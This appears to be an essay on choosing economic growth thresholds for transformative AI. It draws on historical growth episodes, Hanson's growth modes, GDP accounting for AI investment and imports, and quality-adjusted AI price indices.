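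A four-year doubling is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants a single number. It averages out a single freak year, but it still misses some slow transformations. Growth of 15-fold or 20-fold over two decades would count only if it averaged about 19% a year over some four-year period. Christiano's wording needs one change, because world output could also double by recovering after falling by half. Requiring output to reach twice its previous peak within four years of that peak excludes this case.

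Anyone who has to act on the answer could instead use two thresholds. Growth of 6% for a few years could prompt an investigation into whether AI is responsible, and a doubling within four years could show that growth has reached a new scale. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) listed the 30% threshold among several proposals and doubted that any one indicator would have a sharp boundary. They recommended tracking a range of measures, including wages, investment in computing and the share of tasks that AI can do.

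## Comparing the threshold with the fastest growth on record

World output has probably never grown by 10% in a year, but several countries have grown by more than 30%, some of them repeatedly. They did so without AI, mostly after finding oil or while recovering from a war. Large economies with long periods of fast growth, such as Japan and China, grew by around 10% a year at most.

### Oil booms

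Guyana, a South American country of 0.8 million people, began producing oil at the end of 2019. The World Bank's country data sheet *Guyana* puts its real growth at 43.5% in 2020, 20.1% in 2021, 63.3% in 2022, 33.8% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024, with an estimate of 15.4% for 2025. Output in 2024 was therefore 5.4 times its 2019 level, an average growth rate of 40% a year. A country growing at this rate easily passes the 30% threshold and the four-year doubling, and misses only a doubling within one year.

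Guyana's economy was so small that one industry could greatly increase its total output. In 2024, oil output grew by nearly 58% and the rest of the economy by just over 13%, according to the IMF (2025). World Bank figures put the rise in GDP that year at $7.8 billion at current prices, which would add less than 1% to a $1 trillion economy. Guyana could also sell its oil abroad, and its goods exports equalled 80% of GDP, whereas the world as a whole has no outside buyers.

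Equatorial Guinea had an even more extreme boom in the 1990s. Its population in 1997 was 0.4 million, according to *Equatorial Guinea*, a profile by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Oil production more than tripled that year, from 17,000 to 57,000 barrels a day, and the IMF put real GDP growth at 71.2%. Trading Economics, using data from the regional central bank, puts that year's growth at 95%, and Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* puts it at 150%. The estimates differ on whether output doubled. The IMF's directors were already worried about the quality of the country's statistics.

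The boom also lasted a long time. *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*, a World Bank series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows output per person rising from $617 in 1995 to $13,048 in 2008, in 2010 dollars. That is about 26% a year for 13 years, within Cotra's range of 20–30%. Output per person more than doubled over the four years from 1992 to 1996, before it more than doubled in the single year to 1997, so Christiano's doubling test would class even this boom as slow. Oil and gas production has fallen by 56% since 2008, according to the IMF (2024), and by 2024 output per person was 61% below its peak.

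Libya is a somewhat larger example. Its output per person grew by an average of 22% a year between 1960 and 1968, from $2,818 to $13,892, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*. The country had fewer than two million people at the time.

### Recoveries from war

Libya also holds one of the highest one-year growth rates on record, but that growth was a recovery from civil war. The IMF (2013) estimated that real GDP fell by 62.1% during the war in 2011 and grew by 104.5% in 2012. If output in 2010 was 100, it fell to 37.9 and then rose to 77.5, still more than a fifth below where it started. Oil and gas output recovered to 87% of its 2010 level because the country only had to restart production, while the rest of the economy reached 68%.

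Libya's rebound ended almost at once. In May 2013 the IMF expected growth of 20.2% that year, but by November it expected a contraction of 5.1% (Zaptia 2013, *Libyan economy to contract by 5 percent*). Disruptions to oil production had started again.

Recoveries are sometimes harder to recognize. In FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Lebanon*, output per person grew by 46% in 1991, after the country's long civil war, and ended the year 2% above its 1988 level. It appears to be a new peak only because the series starts in 1988, 13 years into the war. Any rule that compares output with its earlier peak needs data from before the disaster.

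West Germany and Japan had the best-known recoveries from war, and both took much longer. West Germany's economy grew by roughly 8% a year in the 1950s, when the country had about 50 million people. In both countries, rebuilding gradually turned into growth beyond the prewar level, so it is hard to say when recovery ended.

### Catch-up growth

A poorer country can grow quickly for decades by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, found 83 cases between 1957 and 1992 in which a country's growth rose and stayed higher for at least eight years. Japan's output per person grew by 9.0% a year from 1958, up from 5.8%. South Korea's grew by 6.9% from 1962 and 8.0% from 1984, and China's by 6.7% from 1978 and 8.0% from 1990. Population was growing too, so total output grew by roughly 8–10% a year in these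 five cases.

The highest rate on the list, 12.7% a year in Haiti from 1990, is probably an error. In World Bank data for the same years, output per person shrank by 5.0% a year. The next highest rate is Botswana's 11.7% a year from 1969.

| Episode | Growth per year | Duration | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana, oil | 40% on average | 5 years from 2019 | 0.8 million |
| Equatorial Guinea, oil | 26% per person | 13 years from 1995 | 0.4 million |
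| Libya, oil | 22% per person | 8 years from 1960 | Under 2 million |
| Libya, recovery | 104.5% | 1 year, 2012 | 6 million |
| Lebanon, recovery | 46% per person | 1 year, 1991 | 3 million |
| West Germany, recovery and further growth | 8% | The 1950s | 50 million |
| Japan, catch-up | 9.0% per person | 8 years from 1958 | 90 million |
| South Korea, catch-up | 6.9% per person | 8 years from 1962 | 26 million |
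| South Korea, catch-up | 8.0% per person | 8 years from 1984 | 40 million |
| China, catch-up | 6.7% per person | 8 years from 1978 | 960 million |
| China, catch-up | 8.0% per person | 8 years from 1990 | 1.1 billion |

None of the large economies in the table came close to 30%, even though they could copy existing technology from others. The richest countries can't do this on the same scale. Based on these countries' history, *Trillions Gained and Lost* (Pritchett, Sen and colleagues, 2013) puts the upper limit on their long-run growth per person at about 2% a year. A single small country can reach 30% growth by finding oil, but for the world to reach it, rich and poor countries together would have to grow more than three times as fast as Japan did at its best.

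### The record for the whole world

*Hyperbolic growth*, an online essay, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in 1860 took 100 years. The next two took 40 years each, and the one that ended in 1960 took 20. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, which means average growth of 4.7% a year. Doublings since then have been slower.

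Growth in single years has been a little higher, reaching roughly 6% in the best years of the 1960s and early 1970s and again in 2021, when the world economy recovered from a fall of about 3% in the first year of the pandemic. Under a threshold of 6% in a single year, 2021 would therefore have counted as the arrival of transformative AI. Christiano's four-year doubling requires average growth about four times as fast as in the best 15 years on record, and the 30% threshold requires growth more than six times as fast.

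Growth rates have changed far more than this over a much longer period. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a series of "growth modes", each with its own constant growth rate. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | When it became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|---|
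| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

Growth in each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before it. A tenfold acceleration would be modest by comparison, although the sample includes only two transitions.

The figure for industry is surprising, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. It comes from the way Hanson combines the old and new modes:

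output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

The parameter a controls how abruptly growth changes from one rate to the other. If a is 1, total output is the sum of the outputs of the two growth modes. Higher values make the change more abrupt, and values near zero make it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for land and labour. His estimate for the change from farming to industry is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology. On this reading, the industrial transition is still under way, and growth should continue to rise towards 11.6%.

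If Hanson's preferred model were right, a threshold of 10% could eventually be met without any new revolution. But recent growth doesn't fit it well. The model has the old and new modes contributing equally in 2020, when growth should be halfway between their two rates, at nearly 6% a year. The IMF's figure for 2025 is 3.5%. Hanson's alternative model, which simply adds four modes together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, close to the fastest that has occurred. When he fitted both models to data from before 1900 and used them to predict growth over the following century, the alternative predicted a 35-fold increase in output and his preferred model a 22-fold increase. The actual increase was 37-fold.

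Christiano's doubling test has a historical record too. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes a search for times when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less. The search found two:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
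- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, and had probably never previously doubled in as few as 24,000 years. At the earlier pace, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

Both cases date from the rise of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because growth accelerated over several doublings. In the list from *Hyperbolic growth*, the sharpest change is a threefold drop in doubling time, from about 600 years to about 200. An economy that doubled in one year without first doubling in four would therefore accelerate more abruptly than the economy did during the Industrial Revolution.

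The data on these ancient cases are too imprecise for a test that depends on whether output doubled in 4,000 years or 5,000. Hanson's series has only 54 data points for two million years. DeLong estimated early output mainly from population, by assuming a relation between population growth and income per person, and the population figures are also estimates. Hanson, *Hyperbolic growth* and AI Impacts all rely largely on DeLong's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that sophisticated statistics can extract more from such data than an ordinary verbal argument can.

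### What "sustained" means

A definition can exclude brief booms by requiring growth to be sustained, but it then has to say for how long and compared with what. Hausmann and colleagues give a precise rule. They plot the logarithm of output per person over eight yearly observations, fit a straight line and use its slope as the growth rate. Year t can then be the start of a growth acceleration if it meets three conditions:

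1. Growth from year t to year t + 7 is at least 3.5% a year.
2. This is at least 2 percentage points higher than growth from year t − 7 to year t.
3. Output per person in year t + 7 is at least as high as in any year up to t.

The last condition excludes pure recoveries. When several neighbouring years qualify, the analysis uses the one where a break in the trend fits the data best. It also leaves out countries with fewer than one million people.

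They call their cut-offs "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary". The number of accelerations depends most on the length of the window, rising from 83 to 125 with five years instead of eight and falling to 37 with ten. Raising the minimum growth rate to 4% reduces the number only to 68. Pritchett and colleagues also require eight years, because over three or five years it is easy to mistake a business cycle or the end of a drought for a change in long-run growth.

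Equatorial Guinea illustrates the rule. With 1995 as year t, the fitted slope is 6.8% a year for 1988–1995 and 32.3% for 1995–2002, a rise of 25.5 percentage points. Because these are slopes of logarithms, 32.3% corresponds to compound growth of about 38%. Output per person was $6,604 in 2002, compared with an earlier peak of $617. The boom therefore meets all three conditions, and only the minimum-population requirement excludes it.

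Libya's rebound fails the test. With 2011 as year t, output per person in 2018 would have to match its highest level up to 2011. NationStat's *Libya GDP per capita*, which uses World Bank data, puts that peak at 30,135 inflation-adjusted dinars, in 1979. The average for 2015–2024 was 11,870. Guyana's boom can't be tested yet, because a start in 2019 requires figures for 2026.

Growth that has lasted eight years may not continue. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of their accelerations for roughly another decade. Growth stayed at 2% or more in 37, slowed to less than 2% in 16 and turned negative in 16. Pritchett and colleagues likewise find that fast growth tends to fade. Among countries growing faster than the world average, an extra percentage point of growth in one decade predicts only about 0.4 points in the next. Gains can be lost even after a decade of fast growth. Equatorial Guinea's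 output per person grew by more than 5% a year between 2002 and 2012, but by 2024 it was lower than in 2002.

"Sustained" growth can only mean growth that lasts for a stated period, because no number of years would be enough to meet a definition that required permanent growth.

### Filters for a definition

Erdil and Besiroglu's 130% rule excludes recoveries. Libya's output in 2012, for example, would have fallen far short of it. The data must go back far enough to include the true peak, and this requirement is easier to meet for the world economy than for Lebanon because no recent war or recession has interrupted the world figures.

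A threshold also needs a minimum duration, but it can be shorter than the eight years Hausmann and colleagues used. They were trying to detect growth of 3.5%, which an ordinary boom can produce for a few years, whereas 20–30% is far above the normal fluctuations in world growth. Averaging over just two years removes the pandemic rebound, since a fall of 3% followed by growth of 6% comes to about 1.4% a year. With an eight-year minimum, growth of 30% a year would make world output more than eight times its original size before anyone could declare that the threshold had been met. Three or four years seems a reasonable minimum for a high threshold, but a low one, such as 6%, needs longer.

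A threshold that counts national growth needs a minimum population, unlike one for world output. The usual minimums are too low. Pritchett and colleagues exclude countries that had fewer than 700,000 people in 1980. Hausmann and colleagues require one million, but that would still include Libya's oil boom of the 1960s, which lasted eight years and wasn't a recovery. A minimum of ten million would exclude every episode of growth above 20% in the table but keep Japan, South Korea and China, so a national threshold of 10% or less would also have to distinguish AI-driven growth from ordinary catch-up growth.

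## Deciding whose output counts

Most growth thresholds refer to world output, and this choice can add years to the time AI takes to meet them. AI could transform one large economy while the others changed little, and the world growth rate would average the two.

### World, national and per-person output

World growth is the average of each country's growth, weighted by its share of world output. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30% in a year and the rest of the world grows by 3%:

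world growth = (0.25 × 30%) + (0.75 × 3%) = 9.75%

If a country that produces a quarter of world output grows by 30% in a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, world output grows by about 10%. That is probably faster than it has ever grown, but only a third of the 30% threshold. For world growth to reach 30% while the other countries stayed at 3%, that country would have to grow by about 111%, more than doubling its economy in one year.

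If the boom lasts, the country's share of world output rises, and so does world growth. At constant relative prices, world growth reaches 20% in the eighth year. By the start of that year, the country's economy is more than six times its original size. World growth never reaches 30%, because the slower countries always lower the average a little.

Kokotajlo argues against using GDP to date the arrival of transformative AI. In reply to a critic, he agrees that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably accelerate in a few countries first. The critic had pointed to Britain, whose population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, about twice the world rate. Kokotajlo thinks most of his objections to GDP also apply to the leading countries, since AI could still do irreversible harm before their growth picked up.

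One drawback of using national output is that small countries such as Guyana have passed 30% annual growth just by finding oil. To exclude such countries, a definition can set a minimum population, name the eligible economies in advance, or count only those with at least 10% of world output. At market exchange rates, only the United States and China are that large. Another drawback is that a country's GDP can rise because a company moves its profits there, which wouldn't change world output.

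Output per person suits questions about living standards, but it can rise because people have died. If a disaster killed a fifth of the population and machines kept total output at its old level, output per person would rise by 25%. A definition meant for people who worry about AI risk should therefore use total output. The per-person measure also counts only humans, so a company that runs a million copies of a model may produce far more without adding to the population by which output is divided.

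### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

Countries measure their output in their own currencies, so adding it up requires converting it to a common currency. Market exchange rates are the prices at which currencies trade. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates are those at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in the United States and the equivalent of $10 in China. The Chinese haircut adds $10 to world output at market rates and $30, like the American one, at PPP. Many services are cheap in poorer countries, so their economies look larger at PPP than at market rates.

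In its April 2026 forecasts, the IMF put world output for the year at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* (Kovalenko) gives slightly older IMF forecasts at market rates of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, out of $123.6 trillion. At PPP, China is ahead of the United States by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times (2026). PPP uses American prices as its standard, so American output is the same under both methods, and China's output at PPP comes to about $43.5 trillion.

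The table repeats the earlier calculation with these weights, again assuming that the rest of the world grows by 3%. The PPP shares are approximate because they combine two editions of the IMF's forecasts.

| Country and method | Share of world output | World growth if the country grows by 30% | Growth the country needs for the world to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates | 26% | 9.9% | 108% |
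| United States, PPP | 14% | 6.9% | 192% |
| China, market rates | 17% | 7.5% | 164% |
| China, PPP | 20% | 8.3% | 141% |

An American boom would therefore raise world growth more at market rates, and a Chinese boom would raise it more at PPP. The choice already affects ordinary forecasts. The American Bazaar reports that the United States should contribute 9.9% of world growth in 2026, compared with 26.6% for China and 17% for India. Voronoi's *Who's Powering Global Economic Growth in 2026?* explains that these figures use PPP. At market rates, the American share would be about a fifth. World growth itself also differs between the two measures. The IMF forecast 2.6% for 2026 at market rates, while its headline PPP forecasts have been 3.0–3.1%.

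Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the better guide to how much people can consume, while market exchange rates are better for judging what a country can buy from abroad, such as advanced chips. The IMF's headline figures use PPP, so it is the natural default for a world threshold, but the definition should specify it.

Comparing dollar totals would count inflation and currency movements as growth. In 2021, world output in dollars at market exchange rates rose 14%, from $86.2 trillion to $98.4 trillion, but real growth, also measured at market rates, was 6.5%.

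### Korinek's objection

A more basic problem is that GDP measures production for people. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, Korinek responded to the idea of explosive growth by asking "growth in what?" Server farms count as final goods because they help produce things for people, but the electricity and maintenance needed by an AI system running on them are intermediate goods. Korinek therefore thinks AI could take off while measured human output stays fairly flat, which he called one of his central scenarios. Real human GDP could even fall if AI systems drove up the price of energy and other scarce resources.

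GDP counts the food that keeps a person working as final consumption, but treats the electricity that keeps an AI system working as an intermediate input. Suppose an economy has only two producers, a translator and a farmer. The translator sells the farmer $100 of translations and spends the money on $100 of food. Both are final goods, so GDP is $200. Now suppose an AI system does the translating with $100 of electricity, and the owner of the power station buys the translations. Only the translations are final goods, so GDP is $100.

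Korinek imagines two islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil and other basic goods to the AIs and buy AI services in return. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services make up only a small part of what humans consume. If humans spend 3% of their budget on AI services, and the quantity of these services doubles each year while nothing else grows, human consumption grows by only 3% a year. This can continue as long as the price of AI services halves each year, which keeps their share of spending at 3%. Meanwhile, output on the AI island nearly doubles every year.

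The objection is weaker when machines build more machines. A robot that will last for several years counts as investment, which is part of GDP whether or not a person ever benefits from it. In Trammell's robot economy, where 30% of output goes into new robots, measured output grows by 30% a year. Korinek's own earlier paper, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), treats people and machines alike, as entities that use resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. Total output is then the sum of what people absorb and what machines absorb. Korinek concludes that an economy run entirely by and for machines is possible. If everything the machines bought were long-lasting equipment, all of that economy's GDP would be investment and could grow explosively.

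Whether a machine economy appears in GDP therefore depends on what the machines buy:

- New servers, robots and factories are investment, even if an AI system places the order.
- Electricity and routine repairs are intermediate inputs.
- Training a new model is research and development, which statisticians treat as investment.
- Copying an existing model onto another server costs almost nothing. The server adds to GDP, but the copy adds nothing until it produces something that someone buys.

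In national accounts, only households, governments and non-profit organisations can consume. If an AI system controlled a company and bought something simply because the system wanted it, statisticians would record the purchase as investment or a business cost, not consumption.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use the island analogy to estimate what they call "AI GDP". They imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and labour. For 2025, they add $110 billion of computing for research and training to $164 billion of revenue from AI services. They then subtract $23 billion for imported electricity and labour, which leaves about $250 billion.

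That is less than 1% of US GDP and similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. The estimate also depends on rough assumptions. For example, Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies split their computing equally between serving users and developing models, because there is little data on the real split.

AI GDP can't simply replace world output in a growth threshold. AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025, before any adjustment for prices or quality, so it would have passed a 30% threshold while the AI sector was still tiny. A better threshold would be based on the sector's size, for example by marking the year AI GDP first exceeds a quarter of ordinary GDP.

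### Four transactions

The effect of AI spending on GDP depends on who buys, what they buy and where it was made. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Transaction | Effect on US GDP | Effect on world output |
|---|---|---|
| A US company puts up a data-centre building, using American labour and materials, for $100 million | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| It installs $300 million of imported chips | None | +$300 million |
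| A US law firm pays $1 million for an AI subscription and sells the same services as before | None | None |
| An AI-run firm sells $1 million of advice to another, which uses it up in its daily business | None | None |

The data centre counts as investment, and Americans produced all of it, so it adds to US GDP even if the company never finds customers for its computing.

Spending on imported chips counts as investment in US GDP, but the imports are then subtracted, so the two cancel out. The output belongs to the countries that made the chips and assembled the servers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that most of the servers the United States imported in 2025 came from Mexico and Vietnam. Any American mark-up still counts toward US GDP. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave the example in ColoradoBiz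 of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to US GDP.

The law firm's AI subscription is an intermediate input, and the firm sells no more than before, so GDP doesn't change. If the firm pays for the subscription by dismissing staff, income moves from the staff to the AI company, but GDP stays the same. GDP rises when the firm uses the AI to do more work for its clients, or when the former staff produce something elsewhere. A subscription sold to a government department or a foreign company would add to GDP directly, as one sold to a household does.

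When one AI-run firm sells to another, the seller's revenue is the buyer's cost, so the sale cancels out in GDP however often the firms trade. Suppose 10,000 AI-run firms pass a product down a chain, each adding $1 to its value, and a household buys it at the end for $10,000. Total sales come to about $50 million, but GDP rises by $10,000, which counts each firm's contribution once. If the last firm used up the product instead of selling it, the chain would add nothing to GDP.

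Trade among AIs can still add to GDP without a human buyer if it ends in investment. If the second firm in the table used the advice to develop a model that it would run for several years, the $1 million would become part of the cost of an asset, and both US GDP and world output would rise by that amount. The measured output of an economy of AI-run firms would therefore grow rapidly if the firms kept building factories and training models, but not if they mostly traded services that they used up at once.

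Nobody knows how much of today's AI output goes to final users. Korinek and McKelvey say most of it is intermediate. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share is final, because most firms outside the AI industry have only just begun adopting AI. They estimate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. If most of that rental income came from final users, AI services could soon add as much to GDP as investment in data centres does. That assumption becomes less realistic as other businesses use AI more.

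Classification mistakes also matter. GPU servers should count as investment, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may record some as intermediate inputs. *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of AI's contribution to US output that official statistics don't show. Even if official statistics miss the whole amount, it is only about 0.5% of a year's GDP.

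### How much AI investment has added to US growth

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, has dealt with similar problems by making "satellite accounts", which gather one kind of activity, such as tourism or the marine economy, from many industries. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) discusses this approach for AI. For now, economists have to infer AI investment from broader categories such as computers and software.

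In the best-known estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The Richmond Fed later repeated this figure as the contribution of AI investment. That overstates AI's role, because the category includes ordinary office computers and software and the calculation doesn't subtract imports. At the other extreme, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

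Imports explain much of the gap. They matter more than in earlier investment booms because so much of the money is spent on foreign hardware. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, leaving out an estimated share that goes to consumers. Its results for two quarters, as reported by Axios, appear here beside an earlier estimate by Carpinelli and colleagues for technology investment in general. All figures are percentage points of annualised growth.

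| Quarter | Estimate by | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | More than 1 | 0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI investment accounted for about 56% of growth before subtracting imports and 35% after. Percentage points are a safer measure than shares, because a share means little when growth is negative, as it was in the first quarter of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at 0.6 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 in the third. They describe the average over the nine months as about 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15%.

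More recent figures show the same pattern. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates that technology investment accounted for 44–50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. But BEA's November revision raised its estimates of both AI-related imports and investment, and the two roughly cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

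The lower figures may subtract too much. American companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that the accounts may not record all of the resulting income as American exports. Neither set of figures accounts for what would have happened without AI. Rainey says data-centre investment displaced home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Some of the workers and money that went into data centres would otherwise have gone into houses, so AI's effect on total output was smaller than its contribution in the accounts.

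The figure to use has to exclude imports if the threshold is based on US GDP, but should include them if it is based on world output. The United States produces about 26% of world output at market exchange rates, so the 1.18 points of US growth in early 2026 correspond to about 0.3 points of world growth. That is a noticeable part of the 2.6% growth the IMF expected for the year, but only about a hundredth of the 30% threshold.

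## Adjusting for prices, quality and free services

Statistical offices can measure spending on AI far more easily than how much AI the money buys. When prices fall quickly, the quantity bought grows faster than spending, and measured growth depends on how much of the price fall the office records.

### From revenue to real output

To calculate the real output of AI services, a statistical office has to:

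1. Collect the revenue of the companies that sell them.
2. Choose a price index, which means deciding what counts as one unit of AI, such as a month's subscription or an answered question.
3. Adjust the index for quality, so that a better model at an unchanged price counts as a price fall.
4. Divide the growth in revenue by the change in the index.

Suppose households spend $10 billion on AI one year and $20 billion the next, while the quality-adjusted price falls by 80%. Spending has doubled and the price is a fifth of what it was, so real output is 2 / 0.2 = 10 times as large. If list prices haven't changed and the statistical office doesn't adjust for quality, it divides by 1 and records a doubling of real output.

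Even collecting data on AI revenue is difficult. Coyle and Poquiz point out in *Making AI Count* (2025) that statistical agencies don't track which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys tend to group these services with other software. British surveys ask whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on it.

Errors in the price index matter less when the buyer is another business. If the statistical office misses a fall in the price of the AI that a law firm uses, it understates the AI company's real output and overstates the law firm's own contribution by the same amount. Total GDP is still right as long as the office measures the price of legal advice correctly. A wrong AI price distorts GDP only through sales to final users, such as households and governments.

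### Matched models and hedonic regression

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to compare the price of the same product at two dates, which statisticians call the matched-model method. This works well for bread but badly for products that improve mainly through new versions. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. In March a rival launches a model twice as capable at the same price, and in June the first company withdraws its own. Neither model's price changed, so a matched-model index stays flat, even though $10 now buys twice the capability.

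Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured this problem using 21,024 list prices for text and code models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, matched-model indices fell by only 7% a year. In the three months when quality-adjusted prices fell most, models already on sale hardly changed in price. The fall came from newly listed models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, which a matched-model index leaves out until their second month. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in its consumer price index.

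Hedonic regression is the usual remedy. The statistician estimates how price varies with quality across all the models on sale, then works out how the price of a model of constant quality changed over time. Zhu's version is

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

where β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and the month effects trace the price of a model whose capability stays the same. Zhu estimates capability from 4,605 scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models also became much more capable, and at the estimated values of β that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted change was therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a price fall of 40% a year.

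That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. One reason is that a hedonic index requires knowing how much better one model is than another, not just which is better. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models seemed to work differently for models released in different years, perhaps because developers had trained some models on the test questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40–59% a year to 29–32%. Each range covers Zhu's three ways of handling errors in the capability scores.

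Because models are replaced quickly, the statistician has to keep re-estimating β, which roughly halved over the period. New models also arrive irregularly, so the index falls in steps. Half of the total fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Measured growth in AI output could therefore vary widely from year to year depending on when a few companies launch their models.

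### The price of a token, an answer and a task

Published estimates of the fall in AI prices range from 7% a year to a factor of 900, partly because they measure the prices of different things.

Epoch AI tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53%, so the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen more than 300-fold in 21 months. Epoch's fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold each year, and its estimates for other scores and tests range from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so it is less clear that they will last.

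A lower price per token saves less money if newer models use more tokens. "Reasoning" models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. If the price per token falls tenfold but an answer takes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves.

For this reason, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they included every model, the reductions were just over half as large.

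Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A customer who always bought the best model would have paid more per answer each year, even though the price of any fixed level of performance fell sharply. A statistical office that averaged query prices without adjusting for quality could therefore record inflation.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, also counts the tokens that models use. It finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. For example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 per PhD-level science question in early 2025. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004.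 But the method assumes that customers constantly switch to the cheapest adequate model, and real customers don't. The decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% two years later.

The price of answering test questions doesn't measure the price of finishing a job, because AI agents carry out a task in many steps and send far more queries than a chatbot does, as Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* points out. Zhu also tried to estimate a quality-adjusted price per completed task, but the only token counts available came from the summer of 2026, and the results didn't show whether it had risen or fallen. This is the price that matters most to buyers, and no reliable series for it exists yet.

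In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) groups models by market tier instead and finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The table shows what each estimate would imply if a statistical office used it as a deflator in a year when AI spending doubled.

| What the price refers to | Price fall in one year | Growth in real output if spending doubles |
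|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model (Zhu) | 7% | 2.1-fold |
| A token, by market tier (Du) | 36–47% | 3.1- to 3.8-fold |
| A token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% | 3.3-fold |
| A given benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 10- to 20-fold |
| An answer at a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | 13-fold | 26-fold |
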